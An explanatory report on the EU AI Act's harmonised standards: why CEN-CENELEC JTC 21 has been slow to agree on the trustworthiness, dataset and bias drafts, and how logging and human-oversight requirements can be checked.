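# Standards for trustworthiness, datasets and bias in high-risk AI systems: why agreement is hard to reach

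## What must a standard for high-risk AI do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and classifies AI systems by the risk their use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, it sets broad requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Two private bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), write those standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee works by consensus, which has come slowly on dataset quality, bias and the group of properties called trustworthiness. The difficulty depends on what the standards have to achieve, which in turn depends on the law they support.

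### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples that include software that sorts CVs for recruiters, exam scoring, and credit scoring that denies someone a loan. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A hiring tool could therefore be high-risk even if a recipe app built on the same model is not. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose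 no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product laws covering medical devices and lifts, among other things. This applies when the system is itself a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Legislators narrowed this route in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Hardly any of the Act applies directly to products in Section B of the annex, such as aircraft and cars. The amending regulation also postponed the high-risk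 requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's association.

With some exceptions for products that other laws already cover, a high-risk system has to meet Articles 9 to 15, and its provider has to meet Article 17:

- Article 9, risk management: find, assess and reduce the risks to people, again and again over the system's whole life.
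- Article 10, data and data governance: build and test the system on datasets that meet quality criteria, which include checks for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: keep a file from which authorities can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12, record-keeping: make the system log events automatically while it runs.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work, the information they need to understand its output and use it properly.
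- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can monitor it and override it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it.
- Article 17, quality management: run the organisation by documented procedures that keep its systems compliant, after sale as well as before.

This list contains no pass mark. A company with a CV-sorting tool cannot tell from the phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" how to measure accuracy or whether a score of 85% is enough.

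### The law sets the goal, standards supply the detail

Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU product laws have deliberately set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission explained this in its reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. For example, EU law forbids toys that would be a dangerous flammable element in a child's surroundings, and the standard EN 71-2 specifies the flame tests and the fastest spread of flame allowed. Parliaments are poorly suited to writing such tests, and even less suited to revising them every few years.

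A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their sister body ETSI writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption of conformity puts the burden of proof on the public authority, as the European Commission notes in its questions and answers on AI standards. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so each harmonised standard has an annex (Annex Z) that matches its clauses to articles of the law and lists what it does not cover.

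Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most providers will have strong reasons to want them. A provider may show by other means that its system meets the Act, but it must then build the argument itself and bear the risk that an authority rejects it. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, in full. Otherwise, they need an outside body to do the assessment.

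The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, disputes the underlying assumption that, for AI, the matters left to standards bodies are technical. It argues that the Act "effectively delegates political decisions" to them. This objection is much stronger for some requirements than for others. Few people have a political stake in the format of a log file, but a standard that set a number for how equally a hiring tool must treat men and women would settle a political question that legislators left open.

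### From request to Official Journal

One AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has now completed the whole process. Its history shows the stages that the drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias must also pass.

It began with a request. In May 2023, before the Act was law, the Commission adopted standardisation request C(2023)3215, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. In June 2025 the Commission replaced it with C(2025)3871, to match the final text of the Act and set a later deadline. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers the same ten subjects as the old one:

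1. risk management
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the Act

Neither bias nor trustworthiness has its own entry. JTC 21 is writing a bias standard separate from the one on datasets, and it grouped several of the other subjects into a "trustworthiness framework".

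JTC 21 then drafts the standard. The committee was set up in June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from more than 20 countries, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides on the committee's work. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the Act and comment on drafts, but they neither vote nor write. The experts have to reach consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but means general agreement without sustained opposition on important issues by any of the main interests concerned. One expert cannot stop a draft, but the drafters have to deal with a sustained objection to something central from, for example, consumer groups or large developers.

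The draft then leaves the committee for public enquiry. Anyone may comment through a national standards body, and those bodies vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the enquiry draft of the quality management standard, went to them in October 2025. Approval requires votes from enough members, representing enough of the population, so that neither many small countries nor a few large ones can approve a standard alone. The draft met neither requirement. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce, reported in February 2026 that the draft also drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each, and the working group set aside five days in London in March for the answers still in dispute.

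After the failed enquiry, the national bodies voted again on the revised text. This formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard passed, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. National bodies must now adopt it as a national standard and, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains, remove any standards of their own that conflict with it.

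EN 18286 had no legal effect under the Act until the Commission assessed it and cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

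Almost three and a half years passed between the first request and the citation, even though other product sectors already had quality management standards to learn from. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, adopted in October 2025, to speed up the key drafts. EN 18286 also settles little about the harder subjects. It serves Article 17, which covers how a provider organises its work, so a provider that follows it still has to show in some other way that its datasets satisfy Article 10.

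### What the Commission checks

The Commission has relied on outside consultants to assess many standards. It told the Ombudsman that its own AI Office assesses the AI standards, with help from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. The officials use the consultants' checklist, whose criteria CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed on.

A standard should be worded clearly enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, so that two competent engineers who apply a clause to the same system do much the same thing. Its tests must be reproducible and appropriate, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way and others can repeat the demonstration. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the provider's competence or resources; a clause that obliged every provider to employ a bias specialist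 would presumably fail this criterion. The standard must also be coherent with EU law without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably.

Each of these criteria is sensible, but they are hard to meet together. If JTC 21 required a CV-sorting tool to be 95% accurate, it would be deciding what the Act means by "appropriate", which looks much like interpreting the law. If it instead told providers to choose a suitable figure, a critic could call that choice arbitrary. A flame test for toys avoids this problem because regulators and toymakers largely agree on what counts as too flammable. Without such agreement, the drafters have to find wording that guides the providers' choice without making it for them.

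The criterion about products is also an awkward fit for Article 17, which places a requirement on organisations, so a standard that serves it can hardly avoid telling them what to do. The Commission still cited EN 18286, so its officials must read the checklist according to the article at issue. The request is also unclear on this point. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", which suggests performance requirements, or rules about what a system or dataset must achieve on a stated test. Its annex also accepts "process-based" specifications, which suggests process requirements, or rules about what an organisation must do or document. The annex adds that standards shall include testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable", a qualification that could help a committee justify omitting a number it could not agree on.

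In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the existing drafts against this checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. If a finished standard fails, the Commission can decline to cite it and reconsider writing its own "common specifications" under Article 41. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to write them at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill gaps. In October 2026 it proposed clarifying when it may use common specifications, as part of a wider reform of standard-setting that The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) describes.

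### Risks to people

The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from October 2024, gives the fullest account of what the Commission's own experts hoped for. It covers all ten subjects of the request, but it gives the views of its seven authors and is not an official position.

The main requirement in the request is that the standards address risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The JRC points out that existing international AI standards tend instead to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, which can easily conflict with protecting individuals. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool risks a lawsuit or a bad hire, while an applicant risks losing a job for no good reason. The employer can insure against the lawsuit or accept the risk, but neither protects the applicant. The request therefore defines risk as the probability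 of harm combined with its severity.

This difference has already prevented JTC 21 from adopting an existing international standard, which would have been far quicker than writing a new one. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, in 2023. The Commission examined it and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. European drafters may still borrow from international work, but only where it is compatible with the Act.

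The JRC also wanted the standards to cover AI systems as products, from first idea to use in the field, to apply across sectors, and to address modern systems, including those that contain a general-purpose model. It wanted binding requirements, because a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. But it warned against adding too many requirements, especially abstract or open-ended ones.

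The JRC accepted that a standard may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds (the numbers that separate a pass from a fail) for every high-risk system. A standard should instead specify how the provider chooses them, by stating which criteria and priorities apply and what evidence must show that the choice suits the system's risks. For data, the brief likewise asks for explicit criteria for selecting quality measures and for proof that they work. This is probably the most that a horizontal standard, one meant for every sector, can do. It succeeds only if the criteria are tight enough to lead two providers with similar systems to similar thresholds, rather than letting each set its own pass mark.

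### The drafts and the articles they serve

The table below draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, and on the scopes in the ETUC newsletter. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft; as of July, only EN 18286 had been published. Article 11 has no standard of its own because, under the request, CEN and CENELEC must cover technical documentation in the other standards, especially the one on quality management. A further document, which StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* summarises, will explain how the standards fit together but will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

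The numbering of the trustworthiness framework has changed. In February 2026 it had two parts, and Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July it had three, and Part 2 covered transparency. The July sheet lists no general draft on accuracy and robustness, but it includes only "major" standards, so JTC 21 has not necessarily dropped the work.

| Document | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
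| prEN 18228 | Risk management, for health, safety and fundamental rights | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets, with measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Assessing and treating unintended bias, from data or from the design of the algorithm | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework: logging | 12 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging, written jointly with ISO/IEC | 12, at least in part |
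| prEN 18229-2 | Trustworthiness framework: transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Trustworthiness framework: human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18229-2 in February 2026; not on the July list | Accuracy and robustness in general | 15 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems | 15 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
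| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

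## Have the trustworthiness, dataset and bias standards really been the hardest to agree?

All the standards that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act are late, so lateness alone cannot show which were hardest to agree on. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, says that consensus was proving most difficult on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. It gives no figures, and outsiders can hardly check the claim, because CEN and CENELEC keep drafts confidential until public enquiry and do not release the working groups' papers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudswoman, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are developed. For now, the public evidence consists of the dates when drafts moved between stages, a few counts of objections,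 and explanations from people close to the work.

### The missed deadlines of 2025

The Commission first wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the Commission's new deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

In February 2025 JTC 21 sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, covering the trustworthiness framework, risk management, cybersecurity, datasets, quality management and bias. ETUC reported that by April the Commission had returned preliminary assessments of all but the bias draft. This review, described above, found problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission has not said publicly which drafts had which problems, so the review can't be used to rank them.

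One of those faults, the way the standards fitted together, does help to explain why one late draft can hold up others. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by James Davenport, who chairs the working group responsible for the dataset standard, outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. The parts on deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data refer to the cybersecurity standard, those on removing bias refer to the bias standard, and the part on releasing datasets takes its terms from an international standard on transparency. If the bias experts change what counts as adequate treatment of bias, the dataset experts have to check their text again.

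In April 2025 JTC 21 still expected its drafts to go out for public comment one after another over the summer. The first, on quality management, did not go out until 30 October.

### The October 2025 measures

By then the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, had stepped in. On 30 September they barred JTC 21 from taking on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until it had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

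One measure gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The other measure shortened approval by letting CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote if it passed its enquiry.

Skipping the vote means that a standard could be published before its drafters have dealt with national bodies' comments. These bodies can approve a draft and still send hundreds of comments on it. Normally the drafters revise the text in response, and the formal vote is on the revised version. Under the October measures, CEN-CENELEC explained, JTC 21 would instead deal with the comments in the next edition, starting work on it immediately after publication. Providers could therefore be following the published standard while JTC 21 was already correcting it.

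CEN-CENELEC's announcement did not name the six drafts. CMS wrote that the fast-tracked drafts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. That would account for four of them, since JTC 21 had by then split the trustworthiness framework into two parts. The other two probably came from risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and computer vision, which were also unfinished, though this is inferred from their progress that autumn. The six cannot be the same six that JTC 21 had sent to the Commission in February, because those included quality management, which was hardly one of the most delayed. According to ETUC, the quality management working group agreed its text unanimously on 14 October, the day the Boards' meeting began.

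Several committee members objected, warning, according to CMS, that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would undermine consensus and could have serious unintended consequences. ETUC also reported concerns among experts in the working groups. Neither source names the objectors, so it is unclear whether they came mainly from industry, civil society or national delegations.

CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that the working groups would see every draft before its enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone. This answers a complaint about secrecy better than one about consensus. A working group that receives a nearly finished draft can object to it, but has lost much of its influence over which options the drafters considered. Without the formal vote, opponents could force a change before publication only by defeating the whole draft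 at the enquiry.

The working groups seem to have kept more of a role than the critics feared. JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account when planning how to apply the measures. According to ETUC, experts spent four days in January 2026 on disputed comments on the two trustworthiness drafts, and three more at a workshop in Delft on the bias and dataset drafts. The Commission supported the Boards. It had told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act. Late in 2025 its officials were still pressing for the "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

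### How far each draft has come

The table compares the main drafts at three points. The first two columns come from ETUC's newsletters. The last also uses the July list from Portail Qualité and CEN-CENELEC's drafts themselves: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity, and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging. Slovenia's national versions of the cybersecurity and logging drafts are both dated 1 July 2026, which suggests that their enquiries opened around then or shortly before.

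| Draft | Late 2025 | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In enquiry | Failed the enquiry vote | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | More than 400 requests to reconsider comments | With the Commission for a check before enquiry | Enquiry draft dated May |
| Cybersecurity | In redrafting after the Commission's review | Comments due to be settled by the end of January | National version dated 1 July |
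| Trustworthiness: logging | In one draft with transparency and human oversight | With the Commission | A separate part; national version dated 1 July |
| Trustworthiness: transparency and human oversight | In one draft with logging | With the Commission | Two separate parts, in development in July |
| Trustworthiness: accuracy and robustness | Committee ballot under way | About to go to the Commission | Not on the July list of major standards |
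| Datasets | No working draft | In revision, due at the Commission by 15 June | In development in July |
| Bias | No working draft | In revision, due at the Commission by 15 June | In development in July |

The dataset and bias drafts are clearly behind the rest. At the end of 2025, ten months after provisional versions of both went to the Commission, the experts were still waiting for a working draft of either (a text complete enough for the whole working group to comment on). Both were due at the Commission in mid-June 2026, so neither was likely to enter enquiry before the second half of that year.

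A late start does not explain this, at least for datasets. The German standards body DIN gives 5 September 2024 as the start of the dataset project. The quality management project was approved in October 2024, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post in Adam Leon Smith's AI standards newsletter. A year later, the quality management standard was in enquiry, while the dataset project had no working draft.

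The evidence on trustworthiness is mixed. In December 2025 JTC 21 planned to open the enquiry on logging, transparency and human oversight on 23 January 2026, and the one on accuracy and robustness on 11 February. It then split the first of these drafts into three. The separate logging draft has roughly kept pace with the cybersecurity draft, but this is weak evidence about the others, because logging is the part of the framework with the least to argue about. JTC 21 may have split the draft so that logging would not have to wait for the rest, though it has not said so.

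### Disagreement, or too much work?

Measured by the number of recorded objections, the quality management and risk management standards were the hardest to agree. The quality management draft received 1,288 comments in its failed enquiry. On risk management, experts made more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which ask the group to review an editor's answer to a comment when an expert disagrees with it.

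These figures are only limited evidence of which standards are hardest to agree. People can only object to a draft they can read, and the dataset and bias drafts had not reached that stage. The two counts also come from different stages. One covers comments from across Europe on a published draft, many of them perhaps about wording, and the other covers disputes that remained after an editor's first answer. Results from the enquiries on risk management, cybersecurity and logging would allow a fairer comparison.

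The speed at which drafters can settle objections is probably a better sign of how hard a standard is to agree than the number of objections. National bodies rejected the quality management draft in January 2026 but approved a revised version within five months, so opposition to it was broad but apparently not hard to resolve. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, had helped to write the standard and presented it as a stronger safeguard against unsafe and unfair AI. The working group had been unanimous three months before the national bodies voted the draft down, which shows that agreement among the experts guarantees little.

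Risk management became easier partly because its drafters postponed some of the work. ETUC reported that they shelved earlier contributions towards a catalogue of risks to finish the standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The bias experts seem to have less they could postpone, since a bias standard with nothing on how to measure bias would be of little use.

The delay also has explanations other than disagreement. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission officials attributed it largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The dataset project fits this explanation. Davenport's slides from June 2025 include an appeal for help, and ETUC noted in its newsletter six months later that the project needed more contributions. The same working group was responsible for datasets and bias, and in December 2025 it had eight documents in progress, although ISO and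 IEC led four of them. The strain extended beyond that group. In March 2025, JTC 21 issued a paper advising experts on coping with the stress of heavy workloads.

Not every delay comes from disagreement inside the committee. The cybersecurity experts had finished their discussions with the other working groups by November 2025 and shared their draft with the Commission. The Commission found that it did not yet meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, and the experts had to redraft it thoroughly. Since then the Commission has said that it will check every requested standard before it goes to enquiry, which should prevent late rejections but adds a step to each timetable.

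In 2025, Smith gave three causes of delay: the complexity of the task, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and requirements for which no established practice exists. He also noted that harmonised standards are often late in other fields. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity obligations until 2025. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, although it raises few questions about fundamental rights, so long delays can occur without a dispute about values.

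The lack of established practice doesn't fully explain the difficulty. The European drafters could borrow from ISO and IEC, which had published five parts of a series on data quality for machine learning by April 2025 and have had a technical specification on treating unwanted bias since 2024. But this material could not tell them how to interpret the AI Act. For example, Davenport asks in the slides how one standardises the phrases "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary", which come from the Act's conditions for using sensitive personal data to detect bias. More volunteers would speed up the clauses on labelling data, but they might well add to the disagreement over what "strictly necessary" means.

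If "hardest" means slowest, CMS was right about datasets and bias but only about some of the trustworthiness framework. It is plausible that the experts also disagree more about these subjects, but the public record does not establish it. For datasets, the shortage of people is better documented than any dispute.

### How the delay changed the law

The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. By autumn 2025 it was clear that providers would have to meet the 2026 date without harmonised standards. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules should apply only once standards and other support were available.

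As a side effect, such a link would have let anyone who could delay a standard in committee help delay the law too. The regulation that the Parliament and the Council adopted instead sets fixed dates, which delay the rules by sixteen months for Annex III uses and by twelve months for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, six days before the first set of requirements would have applied.

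The legislators gave the late standards as one reason for the postponement. They wrote in the recitals, or explanatory preamble, of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) that the delay had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They gave equal weight to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. JTC 21 was therefore not the only cause, and finished standards might not have prevented the postponement.

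Because the new dates are fixed, the rules will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. The quality management standard gives a rough guide to how long the last stages take. It became applicable as a harmonised standard about 50 weeks after its enquiry opened, a period that included the failed vote. At the same pace, a dataset or bias standard would have to enter enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the Annex III rules begin, and providers would have no time to implement it before then. A draft that passed its enquiry at the first attempt could skip the formal vote and arrive sooner, but JTC 21 would then be publishing it without having answered the national bodies' comments.

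## Why is trustworthiness hard to turn into requirements that can be checked?

JTC 21's "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, covers five of the ten subjects in the Commission's request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Some of these are easier to check than others. An inspector can open a log file, but has no comparable way to see whether the person overseeing a system is paying attention. The drafters also started from the word "trustworthiness", which has no settled meaning and which the AI Act never makes a requirement.

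### What the word means

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terms, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, but it does not specify which stakeholders or which expectations. A CV-sorting tool could verifiably meet a recruiter's expectation of a shortlist by noon and still fail to meet an applicant's expectation that her CV will be read fairly.

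Other bodies have defined trustworthiness by listing properties. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI named seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named seven characteristics in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The table compares both lists with the closest parts of the AI Act.

| Property | EU expert group | NIST | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
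|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Article 15 |
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Article 9 |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Article 15 |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Article 13 |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | No heading of its own | Article 14 |
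| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Article 10, for data |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Mostly left to data protection law |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Articles 12 and 17, in part |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No heading of its own | Voluntary codes of conduct |

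The lists overlap a good deal and make trustworthiness more concrete, but they don't specify how to test for each property. "Harmful bias managed", for example, leaves open which bias is harmful and how much management is enough. NIST warns that the characteristics often have to be traded off and that they rarely all matter in the same setting. A standard therefore can't just score a system on seven properties and add up the results.

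### Trustworthy or acceptable?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024) that the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. One of the Act's stated purposes is to promote trustworthy AI, but it allows high-risk systems onto the market once their remaining risks are acceptable, and so treats those systems as trustworthy. After reviewing research on trust and AI in the public sector, Laux and his co-authors concluded that this view of trust is too simple and that the EU is overstating what its law can do. People may distrust a system that meets every requirement, or trust a system more than it deserves.

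A product law can remove some good reasons for distrust without having to produce trust, and an authority can at least examine whether a provider has reduced a risk. Flame tests for toys similarly don't measure how parents feel about the toys. Articles 9 to 15 don't require trustworthiness as such, so a provider that meets them has complied, whatever the public thinks of its product.

This reply deals with trust, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding what risk is "acceptable". Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable" but doesn't expressly state who makes that judgment. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk management standard assigns it to the provider, which must set objective criteria for acceptable risk and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The draft itself specifies no acceptable levels. The company that sells the CV-sorting tool would therefore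 set the criteria for how much risk applicants have to bear. An annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is informative, which in a standard means it is not binding.

### How one framework became five parts

JTC 21 originally tried to deal with this vagueness by working in layers. BSI's *Activation of PWI AI trustworthiness framework*, a notice from the British standards body, describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop the framework jointly with ISO and IEC because of Europe's specific context. National experts received a working draft in November 2024. According to StandICT's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice by one of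 the contributors, the framework was meant to be an entry point to more detailed standards on accuracy, data, logging and cybersecurity.

A standard that serves as an entry point is useful to readers but hard to use as a harmonised standard. The Commission's checklist calls for clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices, while a high-level requirement leaves much to whoever applies it. Each later split of the framework has moved it closer to one document for each legal requirement. National standards bodies keep public catalogue entries for these drafts, so readers can trace where each subject went.

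| Part now | Subject | Where it was before | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Part 1, with transparency and human oversight | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Part 1, then a joint Part 3 with human oversight | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | Part 1, then a joint Part 3 with transparency | German comment period closed on 7 October 2026 |
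| 4 | Accuracy | Part 2, with robustness | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Part 2, with accuracy | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness, which were missing from Luxembourg's July list, are therefore still covered by two new projects, now numbered Parts 4 and 5 by CEN-CENELEC. The drafters probably have material to work from, since they had settled comments on a joint draft in January. But they had found it hard to recruit experts. StandICT's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal, said they were "urgently looking for experts" on both. If Parts 4 and 5 move at the quality management standard's pace, they will probably miss the December 2027 deadline.

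Some other documents also still reflect the old numbering. The risk management draft of May 2026 contains a binding reference to Part 1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the Part 1 that went to enquiry the same month covers only logging. A non-binding guide on robustness from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers providers to prEN 18229-2, which is now about transparency. The CEN-CENELEC entry in the German catalogue still lists Part 2 under its old title but describes its new subject.

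The transparency part has to support Article 13, which lists what a provider must put in the instructions for use, including the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. An inspector can check that each item is there. But Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. This is harder to check, because two recruiters may understand the same instructions differently. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, offers drafters a ready-made classification of the information that different readers need, according to ETUC. The classification can help make the list complete, but readers may still not understand the information.

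### Checking a log

Logging is the easiest part of the framework to check, and CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft shows why. Applied to a CV-sorting tool, it works roughly like this:

1. The provider takes the hazardous situations that its risk management has identified, such as the tool wrongly rejecting a group of qualified applicants.
2. It works through a table of questions about them. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If so, the provider must see that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.
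3. It decides which events the tool must record in order to reveal risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor the tool in use.
4. It builds the tool to record those events automatically and keeps reassessing the list.

An "event" can include an expected change that doesn't happen, so it might cover a recruiter never opening a CV that the tool flagged for review.

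An inspector could feed the tool ten CVs, look for the ten sets of entries the provider promises in its documents, and check how long the system keeps them. A second inspector repeating the test should get the same result.

Traceability still requires some judgement, because the draft defines it as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was working, and engineers may disagree about what is sufficient. The retention rule also leaves room for disagreement, since a rejected applicant may not learn for years, if ever, that the tool was at fault. But even if people disagree about how much to record and for how long, they can check whether a record exists.

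### Checking a person

Human oversight is different because it depends on a person as well as a working product feature. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), describes oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The provider can build the means to intervene, but monitoring and evaluation depend on someone who usually works for the deployer and whom the provider can neither hire nor supervise.

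The contents page of CEN-CENELEC's Part 3 shows how the drafters have tried to deal with this. They divide oversight measures into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening when the system raises an alert, and monitoring continuously. The provider has to consider how quickly a person must react, what happens if that person is overloaded, and what to do if real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Separate clauses cover the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. Others cover training material and when a provider may leave an oversight measure to the deployer, with limits on the residual risk.

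An inspector can check much of human oversight by pressing the override button, timing the response and reading the training material. But testing the button doesn't show whether a recruiter with 400 CVs to review will ever press it. Article 14 requires oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks, and the button can't do that if nobody uses it.

The drafters have partly solved this problem for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on such a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Part 3 has a clause on technically preventing the system from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed. This turns a rule about people into a software restriction that an inspector can test. The second reviewer might still approve the first one's decisions without checking them, and the draft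 has a further clause on reviewers' independence.

The Act names one human weakness, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether awareness is enough, since system design and working conditions can also cause the bias. Part 3 seems to go further than the Act, because it has a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness.

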